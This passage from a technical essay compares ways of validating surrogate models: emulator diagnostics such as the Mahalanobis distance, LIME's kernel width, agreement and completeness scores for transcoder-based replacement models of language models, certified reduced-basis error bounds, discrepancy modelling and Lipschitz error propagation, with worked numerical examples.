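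Suppose the trend is 1 everywhere, $\sigma^2$ is 1, and the only training run gave an output of 3, which is 2 above the trend. At an input whose correlation with the run is 0.8, the emulator predicts $1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.6$, with a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, or a standard deviation of 0.6. Far from the run, the correlation is almost 0, so the prediction and the standard deviation are both close to 1.

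At the training input, the emulator predicts exactly 3 with a standard deviation of 0. With more training runs, it still fits each one exactly. If $x$ is the $i$-th training input, then $t(x)$ is the $i$-th column of $A$, so $t(x)^{\top}A^{-1}$ is a row of zeros with a 1 in position $i$. The mean becomes $h(x)^{\top}\beta + (y_i - h(x)^{\top}\beta) = y_i$, and the variance becomes $\sigma^2(1-1) = 0$. The trend cancels, so even an emulator with an absurd trend fits every training run exactly, and we need new runs to test its predictions.

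### Testing an emulator on new runs

For each new run, called a validation run, the analyst calculates a standardized error, which is the simulator's output minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the emulator is sound, most standardized errors lie between −2 and 2. A single larger error may mean that the simulator does something unusual near that input, and a few extra runs nearby can show whether it does. Several large errors of the same sign in one region suggest that the trend is wrong there. If the large errors occur close to training runs, the correlation lengths are probably too long, so the emulator gives too much weight to the nearest training runs.

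Standardized errors can all look fine when the emulator is wrong. Take an invented emulator with one input and five validation runs:

| Input | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Simulator's output | Standardized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 14.6 | −0.8 |
| 5.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 22.4 | 1.2 |
| 5.2 | 20.5 | 2.0 | 18.5 | −1.0 |
| 8.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 0.9 |

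None of the errors is large, and their squares add up to 4.14, close to the expected 5. But suppose the emulator gives the errors at the neighbouring inputs 5.0 and 5.2 a correlation of 0.9 and treats the other errors as independent. An output well above the prediction at 5.0 should then come with one well above the prediction at 5.2. Instead, the output is 2.4 above the prediction at 5.0 and 2.0 below it at 5.2, a difference of 4.4. The emulator's standard deviation for that difference is only $2\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.89$, so the observed value is almost five standard deviations from zero. The simulator's output varies much more sharply around 5 than the emulator's correlation implies.

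The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account. With $\mathbf{y}^*$ for the simulator's outputs on the validation runs, $\mathbf{m}$ for the predicted means and $V$ for the matrix of predicted variances and covariances, it is

$$M = (\mathbf{y}^*-\mathbf{m})^{\top}V^{-1}(\mathbf{y}^*-\mathbf{m}).$$

For a sound emulator, $M$ is on average equal to the number of validation runs. Here it should be about 5 but is 25.9, and the neighbouring pair contributes 24.2 of that. mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a user guide for an emulator software package, treats a value among the most extreme 0.1% at either end as clear evidence of failure. For five validation runs and plenty of training runs, the upper limit is about 20.5. A very small $M$ also counts as a failure, because it means the emulator's stated uncertainty is too large.

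Bastos and O'Hagan show the same thing with a mathematical function of two inputs in place of a simulator. They fitted an emulator to 20 runs and tested it on 25 more. The squared standardized errors added up to 24.4, almost exactly the expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. But the Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, far above its expected value of about 25, given a standard deviation of 12.4. To find the cause, they converted the errors into uncorrelated ones, each still tied to a particular run. Two of these were very large, and both came from runs with a first input below 0.2, where the function changes fastest and the training runs were too sparse.

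They then moved all 25 validation runs into the training set, added five runs from the region where both inputs are below 0.5, and refitted the emulator. The estimated correlation length for the first input fell from 0.24 to 0.18. On 30 fresh validation runs, the Mahalanobis distance was 51.1 against an expected 30, still too high but much better. The fresh runs were necessary because the refitted emulator matched the original 25 validation runs exactly.

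This example also shows why Bastos and O'Hagan say that validation inputs should cover the whole region in which people will use the emulator. If the first input had been above 0.5 in all 25 validation runs, the emulator might have passed despite being wrong over an important part of its range. Bastos and O'Hagan spread their runs out with a Latin hypercube, which divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and puts one run in each slice. The mogp-emulator guide advises designing the validation runs after fitting the emulator, because a subset held back from the training runs is usually badly placed for finding faults.

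Another of their examples is a simulator of how plants reflect light. An emulator fitted to 150 runs had a Mahalanobis distance of 750 on 100 validation runs, and only 80% of the outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. Plotting the errors against each of the five inputs showed that the errors became more variable once one input passed 700, which a single average error would have hidden.

An emulator can fail a diagnostic test and still be useful. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.001 and the actual error is 0.005, the standardized error is 5, but an error that size doesn't matter to a user who needs only one decimal place. The diagnostics test whether the stated uncertainty is right. Whether the errors are small enough depends on how the emulator is used, and Bastos and O'Hagan leave that judgment to the user.

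### LIME and the width of a neighbourhood

A local surrogate is meant to agree with a classifier only near one input, so someone has to decide what counts as near. In LIME, this decision affects the explanation as well as the quality of the fit. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, describe the method, which takes four steps:

1. Describe the input $x$ by parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image.
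2. Make many altered copies $z$ by removing some of the parts at random, and record the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/w^2)$, where $w$ is the kernel width.
4. Find the linear model $g$ that minimizes $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$ while using no more than a fixed number of parts, six by default.

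If removing the word "dull" from a film review tends to raise the classifier's score for "positive", "dull" gets a negative coefficient. For tables of numbers, the analyst can skip the first step and vary the numbers directly.

To see what the width does, imagine a classifier that estimates the probability of an illness from one blood measurement. On a scale where the patient's own value is 0, the classifier gives 0.8 at −2, 0.3 at −1, 0.5 at 0, 0.7 at 1 and 0.2 at 2. Fitting a line to these five points, with weights from the kernel, gives a different answer for each width:

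| Kernel width | Weight of the points at ±1 | Weight of the points at ±2 | Slope of the line | Weighted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 0.24 |

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the line accounts for. A higher measurement appears to raise the risk with the narrow kernel, make almost no difference with the middle one, and lower the risk with the wide one. Because the example is symmetrical, all three lines pass through 0.5 at the patient's own value. They all match the classifier exactly on the case they are supposed to explain, so this agreement doesn't help in choosing between them.

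The $R^2$ of 0.94 is an average that gives very little weight to the points at ±2, so it barely reflects the error at 2, where the narrow line predicts 0.89 and the classifier gives 0.2. The score was also calculated on the same points used to fit the line. Since the classifier takes little compute to run, an analyst could easily make a fresh set of altered copies and test the line on those.

Gaudel and colleagues found that a kernel can be too narrow even for explaining a single case. When they used LIME on a classifier of wines, changing the width from 0.75, the software's default for tables, to 100 put the wine's properties in a different order of importance. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, because almost all the weight went to the original wine and one point can't determine a slope. Their own version of LIME avoids this by drawing the altered copies from a region that shrinks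 with the width, so that enough copies are always close to the original. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the classifier's gradient at the input. That gradient is usually zero for classifiers whose output changes in jumps, such as random forests, so Gaudel and colleagues recommend a wider region for these.

Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *bLIMEy* that two runs of LIME on the same input can also differ because each draws its own random copies. For tables, the standard version adds more randomness because it sorts each number into a range, such as "between 2 and 7", and then has to draw a random number from that range before it can run the classifier. A reader of a LIME explanation therefore needs to know the width, how the copies were made and how much the coefficients vary between runs.

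### Agreement between a replacement model and its network

For replacement models, researchers measure agreement both at the outputs of the MLPs and at the final prediction. The first measure is the reconstruction error, usually as a fraction of how much the MLP's outputs vary. *DifFRACT* uses

$$\mathrm{nMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(y_j)},$$

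where $\mathbf{y}$ is the MLP's output and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ the transcoder's. A perfect transcoder scores 0%, and one that always returned the average output would score 100%. Ameisen and colleagues report normalized errors of about 11.5% for the largest cross-layer transcoder of the 18-layer model and 21.7% for that of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the first on about 3 billion tokens and the second on about 16 billion. Unlike an emulator, a transcoder doesn't pass exactly through its training data, so even its errors on familiar text carry some information.

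These figures describe each layer when it receives the correct input. When the transcoders replace all the MLPs at once, the errors accumulate, and the next-token test measures their combined effect. The match of about 50% for the 18-layer model comes from a selected set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took random passages from a public text collection and kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" tokens such as the second half of a common phrase. Over all tokens the match would probably be higher, because a small error rarely changes a prediction made with 99% confidence.

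Counting matching tokens is also a crude measure. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the replacement model gives 0.49 and 0.51, this counts as a miss. If the network gives 0.98 and 0.02, and the replacement model gives 0.55 and 0.45, this counts as a match. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, compares the network's probabilities $p_i$ with the replacement model's $q_i$ directly. It is 0.0008 for the miss and 0.50 for the match, which is about 600 times larger.

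Much higher figures have appeared since. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models manage a store of facts about a user. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, they report that a replacement model had the same top token as the original on 98.7% of prompts, with an average KL divergence of 0.0004. The tests differ in almost every respect from those on the 18-layer model, so these figures don't mean that their transcoders are about twice as good.

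Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 prompts out of 150. The 97.3% they report for two larger models is only two prompts fewer. They compared the models at a single position in each prompt, right after a fixed opening such as the start of a field labelled "answer". In one task, the next word should be one of only four commands (add, update, delete or do nothing). They didn't restrict the test to tokens the model was unsure about. The prompts within a task also share a template, so their errors are probably correlated, and 150 such prompts provide less evidence than 150 unrelated ones would.

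A more serious doubt is whether the test measured the transcoders at all. They trace circuits in a model that includes the stored reconstruction errors, and their description of the agreement test does not state whether they left these out. If the errors were still in place, the match should be perfect apart from rounding, and the 98.7% would not measure the transcoders' accuracy. This matters because in the smallest model, switching off the main features for extracting facts and for answering from memory had no detectable effect, and they cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. The figure can rule that out only if the test left out the stored errors.

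A surrogate's small average reconstruction error can lower a model's final accuracy a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the error occurs. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, one version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the MLP outputs. The original model classified 61.65% of the images correctly. Accuracy was 61.20% when transcoders replaced the last two of the twelve MLPs, 54.84% when they replaced the last nine, and 51.12% when they replaced all twelve. But when they replaced the MLPs only for the one token that CLIP uses to sum up the image, accuracy was 61.74% even with all twelve layers replaced.

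These percentages measure how often a model gives the correct label, which is different from how often it agrees with the original model. Two models that each classify 62 of 100 images correctly could both be right on as few as 24 and give different answers on the other 76. In one test, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the last five MLPs for the image patches and accuracy rose to 63.18%. The gain is good for anyone who wants a better classifier, but it is a sign of disagreement for anyone who wants a faithful surrogate, since the two models must give different answers on at least 1.5% of the images.

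Even scores with the same name can be calculated differently. "Loss recovered", a common score for surrogates inside a network, compares how much the network's prediction loss rises when the surrogate replaces a component with how much it rises when the component is removed. Shi and colleagues note that some researchers remove a component by setting its output to zero and others by setting it to its average. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original network and 2.3 with the surrogate in place. If setting the output to zero raises the loss to 8.0, the surrogate recovers 95% of the difference. If setting it to its average raises the loss only to 4.0, the same surrogate recovers 85%.

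An emulator predicts how large its errors should be, which gives its Mahalanobis distance an expected value. A transcoder doesn't predict its errors, so there is no expected value to compare with a 50% match. The best substitute is to run the same test on alternatives. Ameisen and colleagues tested ordinary transcoders and the network's own most active neurons, and the cross-layer transcoder matched the network more often than either. This result supports choosing the cross-layer transcoder over those alternatives, but it doesn't show that a 50% match is enough for a given purpose.

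### Replacement and completeness scores

On its own prompt, a local replacement model always matches the network, so counting matches there is pointless. Researchers instead ask how much of the match depends on the stored errors, for which Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Both start from the attribution graph, with every edge weight made positive and the edges into each node rescaled to add up to 1. Let $P_{t,s}$ be the rescaled weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$. The total influence of one node on another, along paths of every length, is then an entry of the matrix

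$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I-P)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's token embeddings on the output. It equals the chance that a random walk going backwards from the output ends at a prompt token rather than an error node. At each step, the walk chooses an incoming edge with a probability equal to the edge's weight. It ends when it reaches a token or an error node, because neither has incoming edges.

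The completeness score is a weighted average over all nodes with incoming edges. For each node, it uses the share of direct input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.

Take a simple graph in which the output gets 80% of its input from feature G and 20% from an error node. Feature G gets 70% from feature F and 30% from an error node, and F gets 90% from the prompt's tokens and 10% from an error node. A backward walk reaches the tokens with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50$, which is the replacement score. The output, G and F have influences of 1, 0.8 and 0.56, so the completeness score is

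$$\frac{1\times 0.8 + 0.8\times 0.7 + 0.56\times 0.9}{1+0.8+0.56} \approx 0.79.$$

The two scores differ because the replacement score counts only paths with no error nodes, while the completeness score gives credit for the steps that features explain. Longer paths therefore tend to lower the replacement score. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, against 0.37 for the graph from ordinary transcoders. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because cross-layer graphs have shorter paths, which are less likely to include an error node. If so, part of the gain in the replacement score comes from cross-layer features merging several steps into one, not from better reconstruction.

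Neither score measures agreement with the network on anything new. A transcoder with the wrong features could score well on a prompt if its reconstruction there was good. The scores also ignore signs, so two error nodes whose effects cancel count as two large gaps. They can't be converted into other measures of how much remains unexplained, either. Shi and colleagues set a replacement score of 0.61 beside a figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose investigators felt that their graphs gave a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement score is a share of weighted paths, while the Haiku figure is a share of prompts, based on the investigators' judgment of their own graphs.

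### Is the exact match like a fit to a training run?

A local replacement model matches the network on its own prompt for the same reason that an emulator matches the simulator at a training input. Each adds to an imperfect prediction exactly the amount by which it was wrong:

$$y_i = h(x_i)^{\top}\beta + \left(y_i - h(x_i)^{\top}\beta\right), \qquad \mathbf{y}^{\ell} = \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} + \left(\mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\right).$$

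The transcoder plays the role of the trend in an emulator. The match survives even if the transcoder's weights are random, just as an emulator still fits its training runs when its trend is absurd. Statisticians would not offer that fit as evidence for the emulator.

The emulator compares favourably with a local replacement model away from the fitted case. In the example with one training run, the emulator's correction of 2 shrinks to 1.6 where the correlation is 0.8 and almost disappears far away, while its standard deviation grows from 0 to 1. The stored errors of a local replacement model stay at full size however much someone changes the prompt, and nothing in the model indicates that they have become less appropriate. Methods for bounding or modelling the remaining error are meant to provide that information.

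An emulator and a local replacement model also differ in where their information about other cases comes from. An emulator's trend is often a straight line, so most of its information about the simulator is in the corrections. A local replacement model has corrections from only one prompt, but its transcoder was trained on billions of tokens. This is why it doesn't break down as LIME does with a very narrow kernel. LIME has to estimate its slopes from outputs near the input, whereas an attribution graph gets its edge weights from the transcoder and the network's own attention heads. Anything that carries over to new prompts must be in the transcoder, so the closest counterpart to a validation run is to test the replacement model on a new prompt without the corrections.

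That test may be too harsh. Ameisen and colleagues call it a "hard" evaluation, because one error anywhere in the network can ruin the output. It also lets the attention patterns change, although the graphs hold them fixed. A replacement model could fail the test because small errors build up over many layers, even if the features in a particular graph are sound. Replacing only some of the layers, as Chatzoudis and colleagues did, helps to distinguish accumulated errors from unsound features.

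If a claim follows from arithmetic alone, a defender of attribution graphs can fairly say that a local replacement model's failures on other prompts don't matter, because nobody uses it to predict what happens there. But a claim about steps also predicts what happens when something inside the network changes, and surrogates that agree on the original case can disagree about the changed one, as the three lines fitted to the blood test do. So for a claim about the steps on a single prompt, the new cases are small changes made to the network on that prompt, which perturbation tests supply.

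For a claim about acronyms in general, the new cases are other acronyms, and the 50% match on general text is little help because acronyms make up a tiny part of it. A researcher could follow Bastos and O'Hagan and first decide which prompts the claim covers. They might then write 25 prompts spread over this range, with long and short names, real and invented organisations, and different numbers of letters already given. Twenty-five versions of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with one word changed would be a much weaker test, because the replacement model would probably get most of them right or wrong together. The misses might be concentrated in one kind of name, such as those that contain "of" or "the". If the researcher then uses these prompts to train a better transcoder, the next test needs new ones.

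## Bounding or modelling the error that remains

Testing a replacement model on 25 new acronyms would show how well it does on those 25, but not how wrong it could be on the next one. Engineers who use reduced-order models have the same problem, because they build the surrogate for settings they never intend to simulate in full. For some kinds of equation, they can compute an error bound, a number that the surrogate's error provably does not exceed. Statisticians who compare simulators with real-world measurements instead treat the error as an unknown function of the input and estimate that function from data.

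### A bound without the full solution

The certified reduced basis method produces a reduced-order model together with a bound on its error. Hesthaven, Rozza and Stamm (2015), in *Certified Reduced Basis Methods for Parametrized Partial Differential Equations*, explain it for equations that depend on a parameter $\mu$, such as the stiffness of a material. In the simplest case, the full simulation amounts to solving

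$$A(\mu)\,u = f$$

for a vector $u$ that may have tens of thousands of entries. With a matrix $V$ built from the full solutions at a few values of $\mu$, the surrogate's answer at any other $\mu$ is $\hat{u} = Va$, where the amplitudes $a$ solve the small system

$$V^{\top}A(\mu)V\,a = V^{\top}f.$$

To judge $\hat{u}$, the engineer puts it into the full equations and sees what is left over. This remainder is the residual, $r = f - A\hat{u}$, which has no connection with a transformer's residual stream. Let $e = u - \hat{u}$ be the error. Since $f = Au$,

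$$r = Au - A\hat{u} = Ae.$$

So the engineer can compute $Ae$ without knowing $u$ or $e$. Getting from there to the size of $e$ requires one more fact, which is how much $A$ can shrink a vector. Suppose $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and call the smallest of them $\alpha$, the stability constant. Then

$$\alpha\lVert e\rVert^2 \le e^{\top}Ae = e^{\top}r \le \lVert e\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert.$$

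The first inequality holds because $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue, and the last is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by $\alpha\lVert e\rVert$ gives the bound:

$$\lVert e\rVert \le \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\alpha}.$$

A small residual does not guarantee a small error if $\alpha$ is also small. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and a residual of 0.01, the error can be as large as 10.

A problem with two unknowns is small enough to check by hand. Take

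$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad f = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and a surrogate with the single basis vector $v = (1,-1)$. Here $v^{\top}Av = 2$ and $v^{\top}f = 1$, so the amplitude is 0.5 and the surrogate's answer is $(0.5, -0.5)$. The residual is $(1,0) - (0.5,-0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 0.707. The eigenvalues of $A$ are 1 and 3, so $\alpha = 1$ and the error is at most 0.707. The exact solution is $(2/3, -1/3)$, which makes the true error $(1/6, 1/6)$, with length 0.236.

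The ratio of the bound to the true error is the effectivity, which here is 3. An effectivity below 1 would mean the bound was false, and a very large one would make it useless. In the example, the error points along $(1,1)$, a direction that $A$ stretches by 3, but the bound has to hold even if the error points along $(1,-1)$, which $A$ doesn't stretch at all. If $\gamma$ is the largest eigenvalue, then $\lVert r\rVert \le \gamma\lVert e\rVert$, so the effectivity can't exceed $\gamma/\alpha$, which is also 3 for this matrix.

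Engineers often care about one number calculated from the solution, such as an average temperature. When that number is $f^{\top}u$, the surrogate never overestimates it, and the shortfall is at most $\lVert r\rVert^2/\alpha$. In the example, the surrogate's value and the bound are both 0.5, so the true value must lie between 0.5 and 1, and it is 0.667.

The bound is useful only if computing it takes much less time than solving the full problem at the new $\mu$. The norm of the residual can be computed that quickly when $A(\mu)$ is a sum of fixed matrices with coefficients that depend on $\mu$. The residual is then a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The engineer computes the inner products of these vectors once, and then gets $\lVert r\rVert$ for any $\mu$ from a short sum whose length doesn't depend on the size of the full problem.

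The stability constant also changes with $\mu$, and calculating it exactly each time would be too slow. A lower limit on it is enough. Suppose the matrix in the example is one case of

$$A(\mu) = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \mu\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with $\mu = 1$. Raising $\mu$ can only raise the eigenvalues, so an engineer who has worked out that $\alpha = 1$ at $\mu = 1$ knows without further calculation that $\alpha$ is at least 1 at $\mu = 3$. The residual there is still $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the bound is again 0.707. The true error has fallen to 0.141, which gives an effectivity of 5. Using the exact constant, 3, would have brought the effectivity down to 1.7. Hesthaven and colleagues describe more elaborate ways to get closer limits, which involve calculating the constant exactly at several settings beforehand.

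### Choosing which cases to solve

A bound that is quick to compute also helps in building the surrogate. The greedy algorithm starts from one solved case and a large sample of parameter settings. It computes the bound at every setting in the sample, solves the full problem only where the bound is largest, and adds that solution to the basis. It repeats this until the largest bound is below a tolerance. A basis of 20 vectors therefore requires 20 full solutions, however large the sample is.

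The older method, proper orthogonal decomposition, solves the full problem at every setting in the sample and then finds the basis with the smallest average squared error over those solutions. This controls only the average. Suppose there are 100 solutions of length 1, of which 99 point in one direction and the last is perpendicular to them. With a single basis vector, proper orthogonal decomposition picks the common direction. The average squared error is only 0.01, but the surrogate misses the odd case entirely. The greedy algorithm would add the odd case next, because the error bound there can't be smaller than the error.

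In *Reduced Basis Approximation and a Posteriori Error Estimation*, Rozza, Huynh and Patera (2008) compared proper orthogonal decomposition with the greedy algorithm on a simple heat-flow problem with one parameter. Proper orthogonal decomposition had a slightly lower average error, and the greedy algorithm had a very slightly lower worst error. These gaps were small because the solutions changed smoothly with the parameter. The methods differed much more in how much computation they needed.

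Transcoders resemble proper orthogonal decomposition in this respect, because they are trained to minimize average squared error over a large body of text. A rare kind of prompt, such as malware in scrambled spelling, has little effect on that average. Researchers could borrow the greedy idea by finding the texts on which a transcoder's error is largest and training it on more texts like them. They wouldn't need a bound to find these texts, because they can run the network and measure the actual error.

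Rozza and colleagues also report results for a three-dimensional elastic block with four parameters, whose full simulation had 26,952 unknowns. From a sample of 4,000 settings, the greedy algorithm built a basis of 22 vectors. The surrogate computed each new answer and its error bound about 500 times faster than the full simulation, with roughly 70% of its time spent on the bound. The preparation took as much computation as 54 full simulations, so the surrogate saves computation overall only after 54 answers. Rozza and colleagues think the 500-fold speedup is probably too optimistic, because a better method for the full simulation would have reduced it.

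In another of their examples, heat flows through a block made of nine regions, eight of which have conductivities that can vary by a factor of 100. With 50 basis vectors, the largest bound on the output error was 0.0001. The bounds were about 10 times the true error on average and 58 times at worst, and the theory limits this ratio to 100. Going from 40 vectors to 50 had cut the largest bound by a factor of 12, and an engineer can tolerate overestimating the error when the surrogate improves this quickly.

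In a third example, Rozza and colleagues used a surrogate to calculate the energy that a growing crack releases, which engineers use to predict whether the crack will spread. The error bars were too wide to be helpful with 15 basis vectors but narrow enough with 30. An engineer using the finished surrogate could see this from the bounds, without running the full simulation.

### What the certificate leaves out

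These bounds limit the surrogate's error relative to the full simulation, which engineers call the "truth" even though it is an approximation. If the simulation solves the equations poorly, the surrogate can match it closely and still be wrong. Yano's *A Reduced Basis Method with Exact-Solution Certificates for Steady Symmetric Coercive Equations* derives bounds against the exact solution instead, but only for a limited class of problems. A replacement model wouldn't need bounds of this kind, because its target is the network itself, which researchers can run exactly, rather than something the network approximates.

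Time-dependent problems are a more relevant warning for neural networks, because errors can build up from layer to layer much as they do from one time step to the next. In a steady elasticity example from Hesthaven and colleagues, the average effectivity with 20 basis vectors was 1.3, while in a time-dependent heat-flow example it was 9.5. Heat flow is a gentle case because disturbances die away. For unsteady fluid flow, Hesthaven and colleagues report that the error estimates grow exponentially, so the bounds are useful only for short periods and fairly slow or viscous flows.

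### Giving the discrepancy its own model

No one can put a simulator's output into the equations of the real world and compute a residual, because nobody has those equations in full. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, therefore estimated the discrepancy from measurements. They wrote a measurement $z_i$, made under conditions $x_i$, as

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

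Here $\eta$ is the simulator, $\theta$ is the set of uncertain physical constants, $\rho$ is a scale factor and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error. The discrepancy $\delta$ is a function of the conditions. They modelled it with a Gaussian process, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the measurements, as an emulator's does with distance from its training runs. This estimate isn't guaranteed the way an error bound is, but it can show that a simulator runs too hot in one region and too cold in another.

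Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied what happens when an analyst leaves $\delta$ out or describes it carelessly. Their example is a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The work it really delivers is

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20},$$

where the denominator represents losses that grow with effort. The simulator ignores these losses and predicts $\theta x$. The constant $\theta$ has a physical meaning, the work per unit of effort when there are no losses, and its true value is 0.65.

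An analyst who ignores the discrepancy fits a straight line through the origin. With perfect measurements at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its slope is 0.56. At an effort of 6, this line predicts 3.35 units of work, but the machine delivers 3.0. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that more data of the same kind only made the analysis more and more confident in a wrong value of $\theta$.

When they added a Gaussian process for the discrepancy, with little information about its shape, predictions within the range of the measurements were good, but the analysis still didn't recover $\theta$. The measurements only determine the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy, and many pairs give the same sum. A slope of 0.65 with a growing shortfall fits as well as a slope of 0.56 with a small correction that changes sign. They recovered the true value only after adding realistic knowledge about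 the discrepancy, such as that it is zero at zero effort and becomes more negative as effort increases. Predictions beyond the measured range also depended heavily on such knowledge.

Replacement models have a similar ambiguity. A transcoder's reconstruction and its error must add up to the MLP's output, but another transcoder might split that output differently. A good fit doesn't show that the features are the right ones, just as the machine's fitted line doesn't show that $\theta$ is 0.56.

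### What a network would need

In one way, modelling the discrepancy should be easier for a transcoder than for a climate simulator. At a given layer, the discrepancy is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, and a researcher can compute it without measurement error for as many prompts as they like. Predicting it for other prompts is difficult. A Gaussian process needs a measure of how close inputs are to each other, and the residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions. Most new prompts would probably be far from every recorded one, and for those the process would return its prior.

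Those assumptions are also hard to supply. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan knew how friction behaves at low effort, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a transcoder's error should change when "Digital" becomes "Numerical". A more modest model might predict only the size of the error, from simple properties of the text such as its language or how common its words are. Researchers could use it to identify prompts where the error is likely to be large, but it wouldn't show what the transcoder had missed.

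A bound would need two things. One is a limit on the new error that each transcoder introduces, which corresponds to the residual. The other is a limit on how much later layers can amplify an error, which does the job of the stability constant. Mathematicians usually express the second limit as a Lipschitz constant. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x')\rVert \le K\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

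for all $x$ and $x'$, so that it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $K$.

Let $h_{\ell}$ be the original network's residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $\hat{h}_{\ell}$ the replacement model's. The original layer is $F_{\ell}$ and the layer with a transcoder in it is $\hat{F}_{\ell}$. The distance between the two streams satisfies

$$\lVert h_{\ell} - \hat{h}_{\ell}\rVert \le \lVert F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) - F_{\ell}(\hat{h}_{\ell-1})\rVert + \lVert F_{\ell}(\hat{h}_{\ell-1}) - \hat{F}_{\ell}(\hat{h}_{\ell-1})\rVert.$$

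The first term on the right is old error passing through the original layer, and the second is new error from the transcoder. If the layer's Lipschitz constant is $K$, the new error is at most $\eta$, and $\epsilon_{\ell}$ is the bound after layer $\ell$, then

$$\epsilon_{\ell} = K\epsilon_{\ell-1} + \eta.$$

Starting from no error, this gives after $L$ layers

$$\epsilon_L = \eta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \cdots + K^{L-1}) = \eta\,\frac{K^L - 1}{K - 1}.$$

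Suppose a network has 17 layers, each of which adds an error of at most 0.1 and amplifies earlier error by at most 1.5. Since $1.5^{17} \approx 985$, the bound on the total error is $0.1 \times 984/0.5 \approx 197$. Without amplification, it would be 1.7. The first three layers' errors account for 139 of the 197 because they pass through the most later layers. If the residual stream has a typical length of, say, 10, a bound of 197 is too loose to be useful.

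The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every layer's error points in the direction that all later layers amplify most. In the example with two unknowns, making this kind of assumption once overestimated the error by a factor of 3. If each layer's amplification were overestimated by a factor of 3, the contribution from the first of 17 layers would be too large by a factor of $3^{16}$, or about 43 million. Real errors may grow much more slowly. Researchers can measure this growth by disturbing a network, but measurements on some prompts don't prove a limit for all prompts.

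Even the numbers that go into the formula are hard to get. $\eta$ must hold for the streams that the replacement model produces, whereas published reconstruction errors are averages over streams from the original network. If the difference between the two models' streams is split the other way, $\eta$ can refer to the original streams, but $K$ must then be a Lipschitz constant for the layer with the transcoder in it. A transcoder that uses JumpReLU has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a feature can jump from zero to its threshold value after an arbitrarily small change in its input. Attention has one only if its inputs are bounded.

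### When an explanation did yield a bound

In at least one setting, researchers have used an account of a network's mechanism to prove a statement about its behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Running them all proves the models' accuracy, which averages 99.92%, but the proof is very long, taking around $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per model.

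Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding a model allows a shorter proof. They found that the attention head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. A number's position hardly matters. The path from the last number to the output that bypasses the attention head also has little effect.

Their first shortcut uses the fact that an attention head's output is a weighted average. To show that a model answers 20 for the input (5, 9, 20, 7), it is enough to show that it does so for simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other, such as (5, 5, 20, 7) and (9, 9, 20, 7). If neither 5 nor 9 can lead the model astray by itself, a mixture of the two can't either. Shorter proofs also use the account of how attention depends on size, so that the program can deal with many small numbers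 at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, some of which appear here with their average results:

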